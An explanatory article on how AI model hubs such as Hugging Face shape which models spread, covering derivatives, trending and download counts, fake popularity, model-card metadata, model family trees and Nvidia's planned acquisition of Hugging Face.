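# How AI model hubs influence which models spread

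## What a model hub is and what it decides

A model hub is a website where people upload AI models and others search for, download and often run them. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the largest. Much like the code-sharing sites that have served software since the late 1990s, a hub gives each model a page, an address and an entry in a search engine. The companies that run hubs train few of the models themselves, but they build the search engine, labels and default settings and write the rules for taking models down. It is not obvious how much any of this affects which models become widely used.

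### Open weights and what people make from them

A language model or an image generator consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the examples, and the final weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. OpenAI keeps the weights of its most capable models on its own servers, so users can send those models questions but cannot copy or alter them. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change them. "Open" means less here than it does in "open-source software", because many makers do not release their training data and some attach licences that forbid certain uses.

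A hub stores each model in a repository, which is a page with the model's files. Suppose a small laboratory publishes Heron, a language model with 8 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, nearly all of the repository. The repository also contains a configuration file with the model's dimensions, a table for splitting text into the pieces the model works on, and a model card. The card is the model's description page, and software can read some of its fields, such as task and licence.

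Heron becomes a base model when someone makes another model from it. A hospital that wants better medical letters can fine-tune Heron, which means training it further on a few thousand good letters. This produces a full new set of 8 billion numbers.

Training an adapter, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), takes less computation. It leaves Heron's weights unchanged and produces a small correction to them. A typical table of weights $W$ in a model of this size has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin tables, $B$ with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and $A$ with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and the adapted model uses $W + BA$. The two thin tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, under 1% of the original, so the adapter is a small file, though it can only be used with Heron.

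Merging needs no training. Someone combines the weights of two Heron derivatives number by number, in the simplest case by averaging them, which an ordinary computer can do. A quantised copy is the same model with each weight rounded to fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, Heron shrinks from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4 and fits on a laptop, with some loss of quality. Some accounts, the redistributors, do little except repackage other people's models this way. Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's refusal training, which makes it turn down certain requests. Users call the result an uncensored model.

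### From upload to laptop

By the time the laboratory opens an account on a hub and uploads Heron, the hub's operators have already made one choice, called *listing*, which covers who may publish and whether anyone looks at a model before it appears in search. Usually, anyone may publish and nobody looks at the model first. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, the platform governance scholars Gorwa and Veale (2024) compared hubs with the regulated industries that make drones, lasers and nuclear components. They wrote that anyone could open an account on a hub and exchange powerful models "with virtually no policy constraints".

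The laboratory then fills in a form with boxes for the task, the language and the base model, and the hub turns the answers into tags that users can filter by. The hub's operators chose the boxes, so they partly decide how models are labelled. If the form has no box for "no longer refuses requests", users can find such models only through the words uploaders put in their titles and tags.

If Heron's licence forbids commercial use, the hub's operators decide whether that appears as a label at the top of the page or only in a text file (*licence display*). They also decide whether anything happens when someone uploads a derivative under a looser licence. The laboratory might also want to know who downloads the model. Some hubs let it turn on a *gate*, which requires users to log in and accept terms, or wait for approval. The hub's operators decide whether the gate also applies to copies that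 other people post on other pages.

A week later, a redistributor has posted five quantised copies of Heron, a hobbyist has added an adapter for detective stories, and someone else has uploaded an uncensored version. A nurse who wants to summarise notes without sending them to a server types "Heron" into the search box. The search returns eight pages in an order that the hub's operators chose (*ranking*), perhaps by recent downloads or by likes. The original is too big for her laptop, so she downloads the first quantised copy she sees.

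Some programs don't show the user a list. She types one command containing the model's name, and the program fetches whichever version the operators have attached to that name. That version is the *default*, and she may not find out that there are others.

Months later, someone complains that Heron outputs private letters. The operators can take down the page or close the account (*removal*). They also have to decide whether to act against the derivatives, but nothing they do will stop the nurse's copy from working.

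Of these seven choices, only gating and removal restrict the nurse's access to a file. Ranking, labels and defaults leave every file available, so any effect they have depends on what she notices and how much effort she is willing to make.

### The main hubs

Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 as a maker of chatbots. It then built a free site for sharing models and datasets, and a software library, Transformers, that downloads models from the site and runs them. Gorwa and Veale counted over 300,000 model repositories on the site in August 2023. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and over 18 million users. Jensen Huang is chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face. Many of the applications are Spaces, pages that run a model in the browser. The 3 million presumably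 counts repositories, so Heron and its seven offshoots would count as eight. That is too many to look through one by one, so in practice everyone relies on search, sorting or links from elsewhere.

Civitai specialises in models that make images and video. Much of its content is adapters and fine-tunes of a few base models such as Stable Diffusion. It resembles a social network more than Hugging Face does. Gorwa and Veale describe specialised image hubs of this type as aimed at amateurs and offering blogs, forums and community challenges as well as files.

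Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer, with an online library from which it downloads them. Its selling point is that one command downloads and starts a model, so the default matters far more than on Hugging Face, where users normally choose a repository and often a particular file. ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, is a general hub like Hugging Face, but its main audience is in China.

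Gorwa and Veale's definition treats a site as a hub if outsiders can upload models to it. They include GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, because some people keep models there, though they note that it lacks Hugging Face's direct links to the services that put models into use. GitHub matters here mostly because people use it to share the programs that run, train and alter models. Midjourney, a well-known image generator, does not meet the definition because its users can query the company's models but cannot readily download them or upload their own versions.

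### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Investors had valued the company at about $4.5 billion in 2023. Its annual revenue is roughly $150 million. Estrada (2026), writing in *Fortune*, calculated that Nvidia is paying about 86 times that and attributed the price to the company's strategic position at the centre of open-source AI. The price is good evidence of how much Nvidia values a hub's position, but much weaker evidence that the position gives control over what people use.

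Nvidia could gain from owning the hub in at least two ways without favoring particular models. An investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) argued that the company wants models to be cheap and plentiful because more of the money in AI then goes to chip sellers. An analyst in the same article said the hub's owner can see which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the technology press does.

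Nvidia also made three commitments about Hugging Face in its filing with the US securities regulator, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page on a small site that tracks executives' promises. Nvidia promised that the platform will stay open, that people will still be able to upload and download the models they choose, and that chips from other makers will still be supported. Huang's announcement on the company blog also promises that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to build on Hugging Face or deploy through it, but the filing does not include that commitment.

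The four promises cover access and hardware, but not the order of search results or which model a newcomer sees first. That omission could matter because Nvidia, the site's prospective owner, also competes on it. Huang describes Nvidia as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. Nvidia could keep all four promises and still move its own models up the page, though nothing suggests that it plans to.

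Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face has not closed. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still aimed to close in the first half of 2027 and still needed clearance from regulators. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals.

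### Why models are hard to moderate

The operators of a video site can, at least in principle, watch the videos they host. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to judge because a model contains content and is also a tool.

A model can contain illegal material because models retain some of their training data. One study found that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training text and could reproduce it when prompted with the words that came before. If the material is easy to extract, hosting the model is arguably much like hosting a compressed file of it, and few people would say that compressing an illegal image makes it legal to share. The case is less clear for semantic reconstruction, where the model's output matches no single item in the training data. For example, a model can assemble a biography of a living person from facts scattered over many sources,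 or imitate a voice saying words its owner never spoke. The hub's staff usually cannot see the training data, so they may learn of the problem only once the model is in wide use.

A model is a tool that people can use in ways its uploader did not foresee. A single abusive image harms the person it shows and the people who see it, but an image generator can produce any number of them, and someone can connect it to software that posts them automatically. The same generator may also have many legitimate uses. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the notorious forum 4chan, one user objected that "a model is a tool".

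Moderators can judge a model by what its maker intended, what people have done with it, or what it could do. Gorwa and Veale match these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intent is by far the easiest to check, since the model's title and model card often reveal it. To find actual misuse, moderators have to monitor what happens outside the site, and judging potential misuse takes foresight and technical skill that a small team may not have.

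The argument seems right about which models a hub should restrict or remove, though it has an awkward consequence. If hubs mostly go by stated purpose, they will catch an uploader who advertises a harmful use but miss one who posts the same weights with a bland description. Ranking and defaults, however, apply to every model on the site, including the great majority that nobody will ever complain about, and we can infer little about how much those choices matter from the difficulty of moderating models.

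### Shaping demand or recording it

In August 2023, the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face included OpenAI's GPT-2, a version of Stable Diffusion, and a speech recogniser that a Brazilian PhD student had fine-tuned from a Facebook model. It is unclear from download counts alone why the student's model ranked alongside the work of some of the world's best-funded laboratories. People may have needed that model and would have found it wherever it was hosted, or they may have chosen it because it appeared early in search results, and the growing count then kept it near the top.

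A hub's choices may change which models spread, or they may only reflect demand that would exist anyway. The most useful evidence comes from cases in which the hub changed something while demand stayed the same, such as when it introduced a new sorting rule or removed a model's page overnight. If people then used the model less, and did not get it from a copy or another hub, the hub's choice made a difference, but it made very little if a copy picked up the same traffic within days.

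There is also a middle possibility that is easy to miss in download counts. The nurse already wanted Heron when she opened the hub, but the ranking determined whose copy she installed, and therefore how heavily the model was compressed and whether it still refused any requests. A hub could have a great deal of this kind of influence while hardly affecting how many people look for a given type of model in the first place.

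## Search, ranking and download counts

Hugging Face's *Models* page sorts models by "trending" by default. In June 2026, it listed 2,977,069 models, 30 at a time, with links to only the first 100 pages of results. A visitor who clicked through all of them would see 3,000 models, about 0.1% of the total. To reach any of the others, a visitor has to search, filter, change the sort order or follow a link from elsewhere.

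### Searching, filtering and sorting

The search box on the models page mostly helps people who already know part of a model's name. Hugging Face's separate *Full-text search* page searches the text of every model card. The nurse could find Heron there by searching for "clinical notes" if the laboratory had written those words on the card. Hugging Face does not explain on either page how it orders the matches.

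Filters narrow the list by task, language, licence, size and the program that will run the model. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists two new ones. A "Base only" switch, added in May, hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised copy. A hardware filter, added in June, hides models that will not run on the visitor's machine. The switch would show the nurse only the laboratory's original, which is too big for her laptop, while the hardware filter would hide the original and show her the quantised copies.

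A user in *Models page*, a forum thread about a fault in the filters, listed the available sort orders: trending, likes, downloads, date created, date modified, alphabetical, and most or fewest parameters (weights). None of them uses test results. Leaderboards rank models by their scores on standard tests, but they are on separate pages that visitors have to know to look for.

Programs can also search the hub. Hugging Face's *Search the Hub*, a guide for programmers, includes a one-line command that fetches the five most downloaded models matching "llama". Anyone who copies it into a script gets only those five models, with no indication that others match.

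### Trending

Hugging Face does not seem to have published the formula for its "Trending" sort. When a user asked about it on the company's forum, in *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, the only answer was another user's guess that it was "probably not publicized".

Likes from the past week are fairly clearly the main input to Hugging Face's trending score. Sylvain Lesage, who works at Hugging Face, keeps a daily record of the top 20 trending models, and he writes in its description that the list reflects the likes users gave in the last week. In a July 2025 table of models on Hugging Face, Kimi-K2-Instruct, a language model from China released only days earlier, had 479 likes and a trending score of 479. All of its likes were less than a week old, so the two numbers should match if the score simply counts the past week's likes. One match doesn't rule out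 other inputs, such as a discount for suspicious accounts.

On the seventh screen of the June 2026 list, which covers ranks 181 to 210, a Microsoft model with 32 downloads and 15 likes ranked directly above DeepSeek-R1, which had 4.65 million downloads and 13,400 likes. Of the eight models on that screen that were less than a week old or freshly updated, seven had between 15 and 17 likes. About 15 likes in a week were therefore enough to put a model in the top 210 out of nearly three million. This means a few dozen enthusiasts can decide much of what appears on the default list.

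Lesage's record would also help outsiders check for favouritism, because it lists each model's rank beside its recent likes. If Nvidia bought the site and pushed its own models up the list, they would rank above models with more likes.

### What counts as a download

The download figure on a model's Hugging Face page covers the last 30 days. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the company counts requests for only a few chosen files. A repository can hold dozens of files, so counting all of them could count one person dozens of times. For most models the counted file is config.json, a small configuration file that software reads before it loads the weights. Each request for it adds one to the count, even if the weights are never downloaded.

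HEAD requests count as well. A HEAD request retrieves a file's details without the file itself, typically to check that a saved copy is up to date. Someone who downloads Heron once and loads it every morning for a month could add about 30 to its count.

Hugging Face counts downloads more strictly for datasets than for models. Its *Datasets Download Stats* describes a rule that counts everything one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as one download. The published rule for models doesn't combine requests this way.

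Suppose 2,000 people each download a model called Heron once in a month. A software company also uses Heron to test its product. Each time one of its programmers changes the code, four fresh machines start up, load Heron, run the tests and shut down. At 150 changes a day over 22 working days, the machines request Heron's configuration file 150 × 4 × 22 = 13,200 times, and each request counts as a download. Heron's page therefore shows 15,200 downloads, 87% of them from one company that may never have offered Heron to a customer.

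Hugging Face counts downloads of quantised copies differently. Most of these copies are in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file, and Hugging Face counts every GGUF file it sends. If a redistributor keeps five versions of Heron in one repository, anyone who downloads the whole repository adds five downloads to the redistributor's page and none to the laboratory's.

The counter can also miss real use or include downloads that no user made. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer complained that the count did not rise when people downloaded a model. He then added a dummy config.yaml file unrelated to the model, and requests for that file did count. In an older thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model that nobody had used showed 11 downloads. An employee replied that Hugging Face's own service for running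 models in the browser was adding to the count.

Even the all-time totals sometimes fall. A user who recorded them every day reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 6.69 million to 6.00 million over five days in June. Hugging Face staff replied that it was a known issue they were working on. Organisations on a paid plan can get daily figures for their own models through Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, but everyone else has to work from the public totals.

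### How concentrated downloads are

The best figures come from Hugging Face's internal logs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used them to compile weekly downloads for every public model from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the paper's nine authors work at Hugging Face. The paper counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models had 97.6% of all downloads. Under the daily rule, the company in the Heron example would add at most 22 downloads if its machines counted as one user, and Heron's total would fall from 15,200 to 2,022.

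The team then took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. The same models kept reappearing, so the weekly lists contained only 2,875 different models. They make up about 0.15% of the models on the site and received 49.6% of the downloads.

However, no single model dominates. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek-R1 came first with 2.8% of downloads, and the top ten together had about 13%. Downloads are more concentrated by account than by model. The leading account, lmstudio-community, which redistributes models for users of the program LM Studio, had 16.4%, and DeepSeek had 9.6%. Three redistributors together had over 22%. This is strong evidence that many people get a model from someone other than its maker. It is weaker evidence about Hugging Face's own ranking, since many of those users probably clicked a button inside LM Studio and never opened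 the models page.

Longpre and colleagues found that concentration also fell steeply after image generators and their adapters became popular in late 2022, then began to rise in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models gained market share. They used a standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, $\sum_i s_i^2$. It is 0.5 for two developers with half the market each and 0.01 for a hundred equal ones. The site's sort orders existed through much of this period, so ranking alone can't explain either change, and new kinds of model seem to matter more.

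Even after Longpre and colleagues removed repeat downloads, models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of downloads, mostly because outdated software keeps loading them. The automatic tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, fetch a small Meta model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses for anything else. For many of their results, the researchers therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. They also left out every model that was no longer public when they collected the data, so their figures don't measure how popular removed models were.

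*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) gives a much more extreme figure, stating that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of all downloads. On a site with two million models, that would be 30 models. This is hard to reconcile with the 49.6% that Longpre and colleagues found for 2,875 models, even allowing for the different ways of counting. Perhaps someone printed the fraction 0.0015 as a percentage. The correct figure would then be 0.15%, or about 3,000 models.

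Discussion is at least as lopsided as downloading. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected 1,122,334 models and every comment and proposed edit on their pages from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any comments or proposed edits. On those models' pages, activity on average lasted 43 days and involved about two people. Even where activity lasted at least 100 days, most of it came in the first 50, and it declined most steeply on the pages with the most participants.

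Choksi and colleagues followed users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, and found that they stayed on the site and moved together from each new release to the next. Sorting by trending, which uses a one-week window, suits these users well. Sorting by downloads favours older models, partly because a lot of software still loads them. The two orders can therefore give a visitor very different ideas of what is popular.

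### Whether popular models are better

If users reliably found the best models, the ranking would do little harm by sending everyone to the same few. Kahana and colleagues tested whether users do find the best models in four families of language models, each consisting of a base model and its derivatives. From each family they took up to 400 fine-tunes and 400 adapters, mostly the more popular ones plus a random 100 of each. Many failed to run, which left just over 2,000 models. The researchers tested each on the same 2,500 questions about mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and common sense.

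Researchers called a model a "hidden gem" if it was outside the top 1% of its family by downloads, in the top 1% by score, and better than every popular model in the family. They found hidden gems in all four families they studied.

| Family | Models tested | Overall rank of best official version | Overall score, official → best gem | Mathematics score, official → best gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
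| Qwen2.5-3B | 479 | about 57th | 71.6 → 73.2 | 83.5 → 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 650 | 30th | 78.3 → 79.1 | 89.7 → 92.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 280 | 62nd | 55.6 → 69.6 | 40.6 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 617 | 41st | 71.3 → 74.7 | 83.2 → 96.0 |

The gains in mathematics for Mistral and Llama are far too large to be luck. The overall gains for the two Qwen families are less convincing, because a lead of 0.8 points on 2,500 questions is 20 questions, and the best of 650 models could easily be that far ahead by chance. Some gems may also score well because they were trained on problems much like those in the test. The researchers cut off answers in mathematics and programming at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which would penalise models that give long explanations.

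The same table can also be read as support for choosing popular models. Only about one in ten of the derivatives beat the official version overall. In the Llama family, a model picked at random answered 60% of the questions correctly, against 71% for the official one. Someone who knows nothing about a family does quite well by taking the most downloaded model, because popularity is a decent guide for avoiding bad models, even though it is a poor one for finding the best.

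Over 90% of the gems had no documentation of results on the tasks they were good at, so even someone who read every model card would have missed them. Kahana and colleagues conclude that good models stay hidden because users lack information about them. That seems right for a user who wants the best mathematics score, but a company may prefer the official version for other reasons, such as a clear licence or a maker that will still be around next year.

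A hub could supply some of the missing information by running tests itself. Kahana and colleagues put 30 questions to every model in a family, kept the best 100, and gave the remaining models more questions in each later round. This took an average of 50 questions per model instead of 2,500, or about 31,000 instead of 1.5 million for the whole Llama family. Across the four families, the model this method picked ranked between second and fourth on average. A "best at mathematics" sort order would therefore be practical, at least for the most popular families.

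### Whether popularity feeds itself

Measuring how much of the concentration in downloads comes from people copying each other would require releasing the same products to several similar audiences that cannot see each other's choices. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with songs.

The researchers built a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each of which began with every count at zero and showed only its own members' downloads. They measured a song's quality by its downloads among people who saw no counts.

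In all eight worlds, the most popular songs had larger market shares, and the least popular had smaller ones, than among people who chose without seeing the counts. Which songs became hits also varied between worlds. On average, a song's market share differed more between pairs of worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts, so chance variation in taste could not explain the differences. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

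The researchers ran the experiment twice. In one version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the other, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater with the sorted column, which is much closer to what a hub does. The difference suggests that order adds to the effect of the download counts, though the layout also changed between versions.

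*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up study with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity figures so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Software may be different. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, ran two experiments on live sites. The first used 622 new Python packages with pages on GitHub, where users can star a project much as Hugging Face users like a model. The researchers arranged extra stars for 100 packages chosen at random, and for 25 of those they also bought 50 stars each. The typical package among those 25 gained 69 more stars than a package left alone, but the extra stars had no detectable effect on downloads or any measure of GitHub activity over the following months. In the second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times, again with no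 detectable effect on later downloads.

Shen and Sood suggest that programmers look at the code and documentation because picking a bad package can leave them with broken software. They also point to an earlier experiment on a news site, in which fake upvotes attracted more upvotes on some topics but not on posts about information technology. But their own results don't rule out a sizeable effect. For the inflated download counts, the margin of error includes an increase of up to 73% of the average package's downloads. Shen and Sood also deliberately kept the number of stars low enough that no package would reach GitHub's trending page, so they tested whether people respond to a bigger number but not what happens when that number moves a project up a list.

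That gap matters for model hubs, where ranking influences users mainly through a model's position in the list. Hugging Face could close it by shuffling the list for a small random share of visitors and comparing their downloads with those of other visitors, but it does not appear to have published such a test. For now, the effect of ranking on model downloads has to be inferred from studies of songs and code.

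Which of the two is the better guide probably depends on who is choosing. An engineer picking a base model for a product will test several, much as a programmer tries out packages. The nurse is closer to a teenager choosing a song, because the five quantised copies of Heron look nearly the same to her and she loses little if she picks the second best. If so, ranking has most influence over the choice between near-identical models, and much less over whether people pick a good model or a bad one. It may influence software that picks models by itself more than it influences the engineer or the nurse. Shen and Sood raise this worry about AI coding tools, which install packages with little human scrutiny.

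### Fake stars and fake likes

People buy popularity where it counts, and GitHub has the best-documented market. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the site's public activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. The first was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The second was a group of at least 50 accounts that together gave each of ten or more projects at least 25 stars within 30 days. Sellers find it hard to avoid both patterns because they have to deliver the stars on time from a limited number of accounts.

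The search found 6 million suspected fake stars. After excluding projects that had probably not bought theirs, He and colleagues were left with 18,617 that had run a fake-star campaign. The practice surged in 2024, and 16.66% of projects that received at least 50 stars that July had a campaign behind them. Most projects with campaigns had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably disguised malware. Among those still online, AI was the largest category after spam.

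GitHub forbids bought stars and seems to catch most of the projects that use them. By January 2025, 90% of the projects with campaigns to buy stars had disappeared, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars, though some owners may have deleted their own projects. Only 78 of the projects with campaigns appeared on GitHub's trending page, according to an archive that covers five programming languages. GitHub's trending formula apparently depends on more than the number of stars.

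There is no comparable estimate for Hugging Face. Lesage warns in the description of his trending record that some users may be tempted to generate fake likes, but he gives no figures. The June 2026 list suggests that the temptation is real, since 50 likes would have been more than three times what a new model needed to reach the top 210. Sellers of GitHub stars usually offer at least that many at a time. Downloads look even easier to fake, because a HEAD request counts as a download but transfers no weights. Hugging Face may filter out such traffic, but its published counting rules do not mention any filtering.

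The benefit to buyers is less clear. A study by He and colleagues found that fake stars brought in some real attention for less than two months and were a liability after that. Shen and Sood found no extra genuine stars on the projects they had promoted, so the brief boost may depend on bigger purchases or on other advertising by the same owners. Two months of attention would be of little use to a start-up that wants lasting users, but it is long enough for someone spreading malware, and 84% of the projects with campaigns were active for less than ten days.

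## Tags, model cards and records of descent

The filters on Hugging Face's models page can only use what a model's record contains, most of which comes from the uploader. The model card is a text file, README.md, with a short header of machine-readable fields above ordinary prose. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site computes most of the tags under a model's name from this header. Uploaders can type the header by hand or fill in a form, and many training programs write part of it automatically. All of this is optional, and Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a lesson for beginners, states that cards "are not a requirement" for publishing a model.

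### One header, line by line

Suppose the hospital that fine-tuned Heron to write medical letters uploads the result with this header:

```
---
pipeline_tag: text-generation
library_name: transformers
language:
  - en
license: apache-2.0
datasets:
  - northgate/clinic-letters
base_model: heron-lab/heron-8b
tags:
  - medical
---
```

| Line | What the hub does with it | If the line is missing or wrong |
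|---|---|---|
| pipeline_tag | Sets the task filter and the type of demo on the page | The hub often infers the task. A wrong value puts the model in the wrong list |
| library_name | Sets the library filter and the sample code for loading the model | The model drops out of the Transformers filter |
| language | Sets the language filter | People who filter for English don't see the model |
| license | Sets the licence label and filter | People who filter by licence don't see the model |
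| datasets | Links the model to its training data | People who filter by that dataset don't see the model |
| base_model | Links the model to Heron and lists it among Heron's derivatives | The model is missing from Heron's family, or appears in another |
| tags | Adds any other word the uploader chooses | People who filter by "medical" don't see the model |

The hub can fill in some missing tags. For models that use the Transformers library, it infers the task from config.json, the small file also used to count downloads. It recognises a few other libraries by their file types. It used to treat any repository with a config.json and no other sign of its library as a Transformers model, but it stopped doing so for repositories created after August 2024. If the hospital forgets the library line, its model may lose its task label too. The library also affects the download count, since Hugging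 Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* lists download tracking among the benefits of using a library registered with the site. Hugging Face describes no similar fallback for language, datasets or base model.

On one screen of Hugging Face's models list from June 2026, six of the 30 models had no task label. One was Sakura-GalTransl, a translation model with 69,300 downloads, which anyone filtering for translation would have missed. Another was a quantised copy of Fugaku-LLM. The larger original was labelled "Text Generation", so filtering by that task would have shown the original but not the copy. A search by name would still have found both.

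### Whether labels bring downloads

People download labelled models far more than unlabelled ones. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 1,048,575 models from January 2025 and found that 50.8% had no task label. The labelled models averaged 2,168 downloads and the others 168. (The total is exactly the number of rows that fit below a header in an Excel sheet, so a spreadsheet may have cut the list short.)

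Much of this thirteenfold gap probably comes from the kinds of models that go unlabelled. Ajibode and colleagues suggest that most unlabelled models are experiments or inactive projects, which few people would want even with labels. A few very popular models can also raise an average a lot. *Learning From the Best* (2026), which compared popular with unpopular models, found only a small association between downloads and having a task label or library field. The popular models' cards were about twice as long, with a median of 451 words, but makers may write more once a model has users.

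Nobody seems to have added labels to a random set of models and measured the change in downloads. The effect may well be modest, because filters affect only people who use them. According to Hugging Face's release checklist, most users discover models through social media, chat channels or newsletters.

### The family tree

Hugging Face uses the base_model line to place a model in a "model tree", which sorts derivatives into fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies. The site infers the type of derivative unless the uploader states it. A merge can list several parents.

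*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the records of 1.86 million models to map model families across the whole site. One family of 147 models descends from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which has 18 direct derivatives, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own, but the family extends over five generations. Some lineages elsewhere on the site reach nearly 40 generations.

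These trees also help trace problems in training data. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) points out that a derivative implicitly inherits its ancestors' training data. If Heron's training data turned out to contain private letters, the tree would show which other models might repeat them.

However, the trees contain only what uploaders declare. An undated count in librarian-bots' *Base model explorer* found that 37.61% of about 889,000 models named a base model. The rest include original models, which have no parent to name. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) gives a better idea of the gaps. It surveyed over 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card, or had one with nothing useful about the model's origins. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining cards named the direct parent. Many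 named only the original model at the root of the family.

Naming the root instead of the direct parent can mislead users. If a redistributor compresses the hospital's version and lists Heron as its base, the copy appears in the tree as a compressed Heron. The nurse could then install a letter-writing model when she wanted the general one. Leaving the line out causes a different problem, because the "Base only" switch probably relies on declared parents and would then treat an undeclared derivative as an original. Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026) also describes a filter that does the reverse and can, for example, list every adapter on the site. An undeclared adapter would presumably be missing from that list.

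Software can recover some of the missing information. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined 2,055 derivatives whose parents were known, using a dataset that contained the text of their cards but not the headers. The first model named in the text was the right parent 54% of the time. Ajibode and colleagues trained a program to predict missing fields from a model's tags and the names of the settings in config.json. It predicted the task correctly for 91.3% of models. When they used it to fill in how each derivative was made, the number of traceable chains of descent rose from 31,795 to 131,788. A hub could offer such predictions to uploaders as suggestions, but they are too unreliable to prove that someone broke a licence.

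### What changes from parent to derivative

Laufer and colleagues measured how often a derivative's record differs from its parent's. For a field that can hold several values, such as language, they used

$$1 - \frac{|P \cap C|}{|P \cup C|},$$

where $P$ is the parent's set of values and $C$ is the derivative's. If Heron lists English, French, German and Spanish and the hospital's version lists only English, they share one language out of four, so the change is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$.

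Derivatives had a different task from their parent in 23% of cases and a different licence in 15%, usually a less restrictive one. Base models tended to list many languages, while derivatives listed one or a few, most often English. A derivative's card was about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30% of derivatives had cards that included the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

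Laufer and colleagues see signs of outside pressure in these changes, such as strong demand for products in English. Part of their evidence is a comparison of the records' wording that gave rare terms more weight. In that comparison, two fine-tunes of the same model resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would leave each fine-tune closer to the parent than to the other, so something is pushing derivatives in the same direction.

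Demand could explain this pattern, but so could training software. If two hobbyists fine-tune Heron with the same program, it may write nearly the same header for both models. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that changes to Hugging Face's fields and automatic text affect what people report. A model's record can also change without a matching change in the model. The hospital's version may still write decent French, but a French speaker who filters by language won't see it.

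### Missing tests and warnings

Cards rarely describe a model's evaluation or risks, which a cautious user would most want to know about. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, checked 456,545 models that were on Hugging Face in June 2024 and ready to use. Only 15.9% had any documentation of how the maker had evaluated the model, and 2.2% had any on risks, biases or limitations. Some programs create cards with "More information needed" under every standard heading. Chakraborti and colleagues excluded such text, so they found far fewer risk sections than earlier studies had.

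Other studies give different figures, largely because they cover different models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of cards, but it covered only 100 cards, too few to draw strong conclusions about a site with millions of models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that the model-card section was 19.5% complete on average in 97,940 automatically generated lists of each model's components and origins. Longpre and colleagues, who compiled the download figures from Hugging Face's logs, hired four annotators because cards and metadata lacked some of the facts they needed.

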